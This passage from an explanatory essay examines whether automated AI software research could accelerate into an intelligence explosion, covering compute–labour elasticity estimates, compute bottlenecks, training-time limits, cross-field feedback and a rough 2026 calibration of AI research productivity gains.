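Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also worked on Cunningham and colleagues' paper, tried to estimate the elasticity from decisions at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee.

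They ran the calculation in two ways:

- With compute measured as the total amount of calculation, the elasticity is 2.58. Labour and compute are then good substitutes, and a software intelligence explosion remains possible.
- With compute measured as the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

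The results conflict because leading models grew so quickly. Companies bought far more computing power per researcher, but each experiment near the frontier also needed far more of it. Whitfill and Wu prefer the estimate based on frontier experiments. They reason that if total computing power were the right measure, adjusting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer.

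Cunningham and colleagues call their findings inconclusive, and their data are too weak to settle the matter. They had one figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute, from OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This practically assumes that the number of frontier experiments stayed constant, which could badly distort the lower estimate. The staff figures include people who don't do research, and many of the wages are guesses.

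### Ways around a shortage of compute

To account for fixed compute, Eth and Davidson halved both ends of their range for the software return, to 0.5 and 2, which has the same effect as setting s at 0.5. They did not reduce it further because they thought AI researchers could find ways to work with less compute.

Their most important argument is that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If researchers could train a model of GPT-3's size on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments that once needed a data centre. If the computing power needed for a useful experiment falls exactly as fast as software improves, effective labour and the number of experiments both rise in proportion to A. The condition is then r > 1 again, no matter how poorly one substitutes for the other.

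But if researchers must test each idea on a model as large as the best one available, this advantage disappears. Better software improves experiments and leading models together, so a fixed stock of chips still supports the same number of frontier experiments. Much of the disagreement about compute is therefore about how large an experiment has to be. In an intermediate case, each doubling of software efficiency might raise the number of useful experiments by about 41%, or half a doubling. If labour's share were a third and the exponents were fixed, effort would rise with the two-thirds power of A, and the return would have to exceed 1.5.

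Some evidence suggests that small experiments are enough for certain purposes. OpenAI predicted several properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. However, a fixed saving in compute makes research faster without changing r. To raise r, researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments as software improved.

Eth and Davidson expect that abundant AI labour would help with this. Automated researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, choose the most informative tests and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. They could also concentrate on prompts, short additional training and the software around a model, all of which need relatively little compute. More speculatively, they might replace machine learning with systems they design directly. These suggestions are plausible, but their effects have not been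 measured, and Eth and Davidson concede that the workarounds could slow progress substantially.

Past data may also give too optimistic a picture. As computers grew, researchers could look for the easiest improvements at each new scale, where nobody had searched before. With fixed compute, they would have to keep searching at the same scale, and ideas could get harder to find much faster.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise a model's capability only up to a level set by its training compute. Further improvements to the algorithms then don't help until the company gets more chips. They also give the counterargument that growing compute may have led researchers to find algorithms that work best at large scale. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs,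 as university laboratories already do.

### If compute keeps growing

Chip research benefited from factories and equipment that grew along with it. The compute available for AI research has grown even faster. The training compute of leading models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. Companies have spent most of their research computing budgets on experiments. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went into the final training of models it released.

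If compute continued to grow after AI systems had taken over the labour, a loop too weak to accelerate on its own could still make progress much faster. Suppose that compute for AI labour and compute for experiments both grow at a rate g_c. AI labour then grows at g_A + g_c, because the software and the number of chips both improve. Under balanced growth:

g_A = r × (s × g_A + g_c), and therefore g_A = r × g_c / (1 − s × r)

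If r is 1.2 and s is a third, software efficiency grows twice as fast as compute. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, efficiency eventually improves about 11-fold a year. With human researchers whose numbers grow 2.5-fold a year, efficiency would improve less than fourfold a year under the same assumptions. Automation would therefore make progress much faster, without an explosion, for as long as companies could keep buying chips at that rate.

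AI software research may not be able to meet the same conditions. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and the size of the economy as possible limits. Local political opposition has already had an effect, leading to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But more capable AI could earn more revenue, which would pay for more compute. This loop resembles the one that paid for chip factories, and Cunningham and colleagues show that it could in principle sustain an acceleration by itself.

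Data could also run short. Filtering the text used in pre-training probably gives a one-time gain, but companies may be able to automate how they produce training environments and other specialised data. If they can, data would become another input that grows with the technology.

### Training time

New software usually has to go into a new model before it can improve the next round of research, and training that model can take months. Eth and Davidson think this would delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it, because companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. Suppose a run takes two months and efficiency then improves 30-fold. A company could make the next run three times as fast and still have a tenfold gain left for building a more powerful model. If this happened after every run, the runs would take two months, then 20 days, then about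 a week, and however many there were, their total training time would stay under three months.

Ord examines what happens if the series can't continue. He calls the time it takes to complete one loop the "generation time". If it is always a month, a system can improve only 12 times in a year. Twelve finite improvements produce a finite result, however large each one is. Progress can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

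The time each round takes must also shrink fast enough. If rounds take a month, half a month, a quarter and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two months. If they take a month, half a month, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, and only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. When infinitely many rounds do fit into a finite time, a small fixed gain in each round is enough to pass any level within that time.

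This corrects the simple equation for r above 1, which assumes that every improvement takes effect at once and under which progress therefore reaches infinity within months. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. He expects progress to accelerate while AI systems shorten the loop from human to machine speed, and then perhaps to continue at a fast but constant exponential rate until it nears some limit.

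A minimum generation time prevents efficiency from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it still permits very rapid progress. An improvement of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 40 doublings. If every round doubled efficiency, this would take 40 weeks with one-week rounds and ten years with three-month rounds. The shortest possible training run may therefore matter more in practice than whether the return is 1.5 or 2.5.

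Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether progress would become infinite in a finite time. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising at that rate, the technology would improve faster and faster but never become infinitely good. Similarly, an estimate of r above 1 shows that the loop would accelerate under current conditions, but the return could fall later, or the generation time could stop shrinking.

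### Research fields that reinforce one another

A single return for all AI software leaves out the possibility that several fields speed one another up. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, an April 2026 working paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, develops a general theory of how this happens. Cunningham and colleagues use the theory to study feedback between different kinds of AI research and between AI and the wider economy.

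The theory puts the effects of every field on every other into a table of elasticities. Each entry is the percentage rise in one field's new progress when another field's technology improves by 1%. Progress accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1.

For example, suppose that a 1% improvement in AI software raises new software progress by 0.8%, and that the same is true of chips. Alone, each field would slow down. But if a 1% improvement in either field also raises new progress in the other by 0.3%, the eigenvalue is 0.8 + 0.3, or 1.1, and both accelerate. If the effect on the other field were only 0.1%, the eigenvalue would be 0.9 and both would slow down.

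Cunningham and colleagues apply this to the efficiency of training and running AI systems. A more capable model can find ways to run these systems more cheaply, which lets a company run more of them to improve the next model. They consider this loop weak currently, citing the NanoGPT test, in which extra spending on AI agents soon stopped helping.

The theory is useful because two separate estimates of r below 1 don't prove that the fields would slow down together. But applying it requires an elasticity for every link, and researchers have measured few of them. Davidson and his co-authors assume that AI can do research as well as a person. The condition also treats the elasticities as fixed, so it can describe the start of an acceleration but not how long it would last. In the version with economic feedback, Cunningham and colleagues also assume that compute and data accumulate in proportion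 to output.

### A rough calibration for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also asked whether AI systems already help research enough to sustain an acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

Across models, each 1% increase in training compute adds about 0.065 points, so one point takes roughly 15% more compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better software has the same effect as more compute. They also set the return to research at 1, since both software efficiency and research effort appear to triple every year. Gaining one point then requires about 15% more research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must make research at least 15% more productive.

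They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, while studies from early 2025 had found no clear benefit. They get 9% by compounding that fourfold gain evenly over the 16 points by which Opus 4.8 outscores Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

Both numbers could easily change. The table shows how, using the same method.

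| Change in assumption | Gain needed per point | Gain found per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Software improves 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% |
| Software improves 10-fold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Engineers are twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, with s = 1/3 | 15% | 3% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | about 17% |

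Ho's best guess of tenfold software progress would put AI research above the threshold, but only if the engineers' answers were accurate. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Even a correct figure for engineers would overstate the effect on research as a whole if experiments limited its pace. The evidence therefore supports the downward corrections better than the upward correction for faster software progress.

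The last row is harder to dismiss because the newest models could have a much larger effect than the average since February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues say the gain per point is probably rising. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

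If companies are using far more compute to run AI researchers, as OpenAI's figure suggests, total research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year. Unless software progress has sped up to match, the return is below 1 and each point must raise productivity by more than 15%. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out because they had no data on how much companies spend on running AI researchers.
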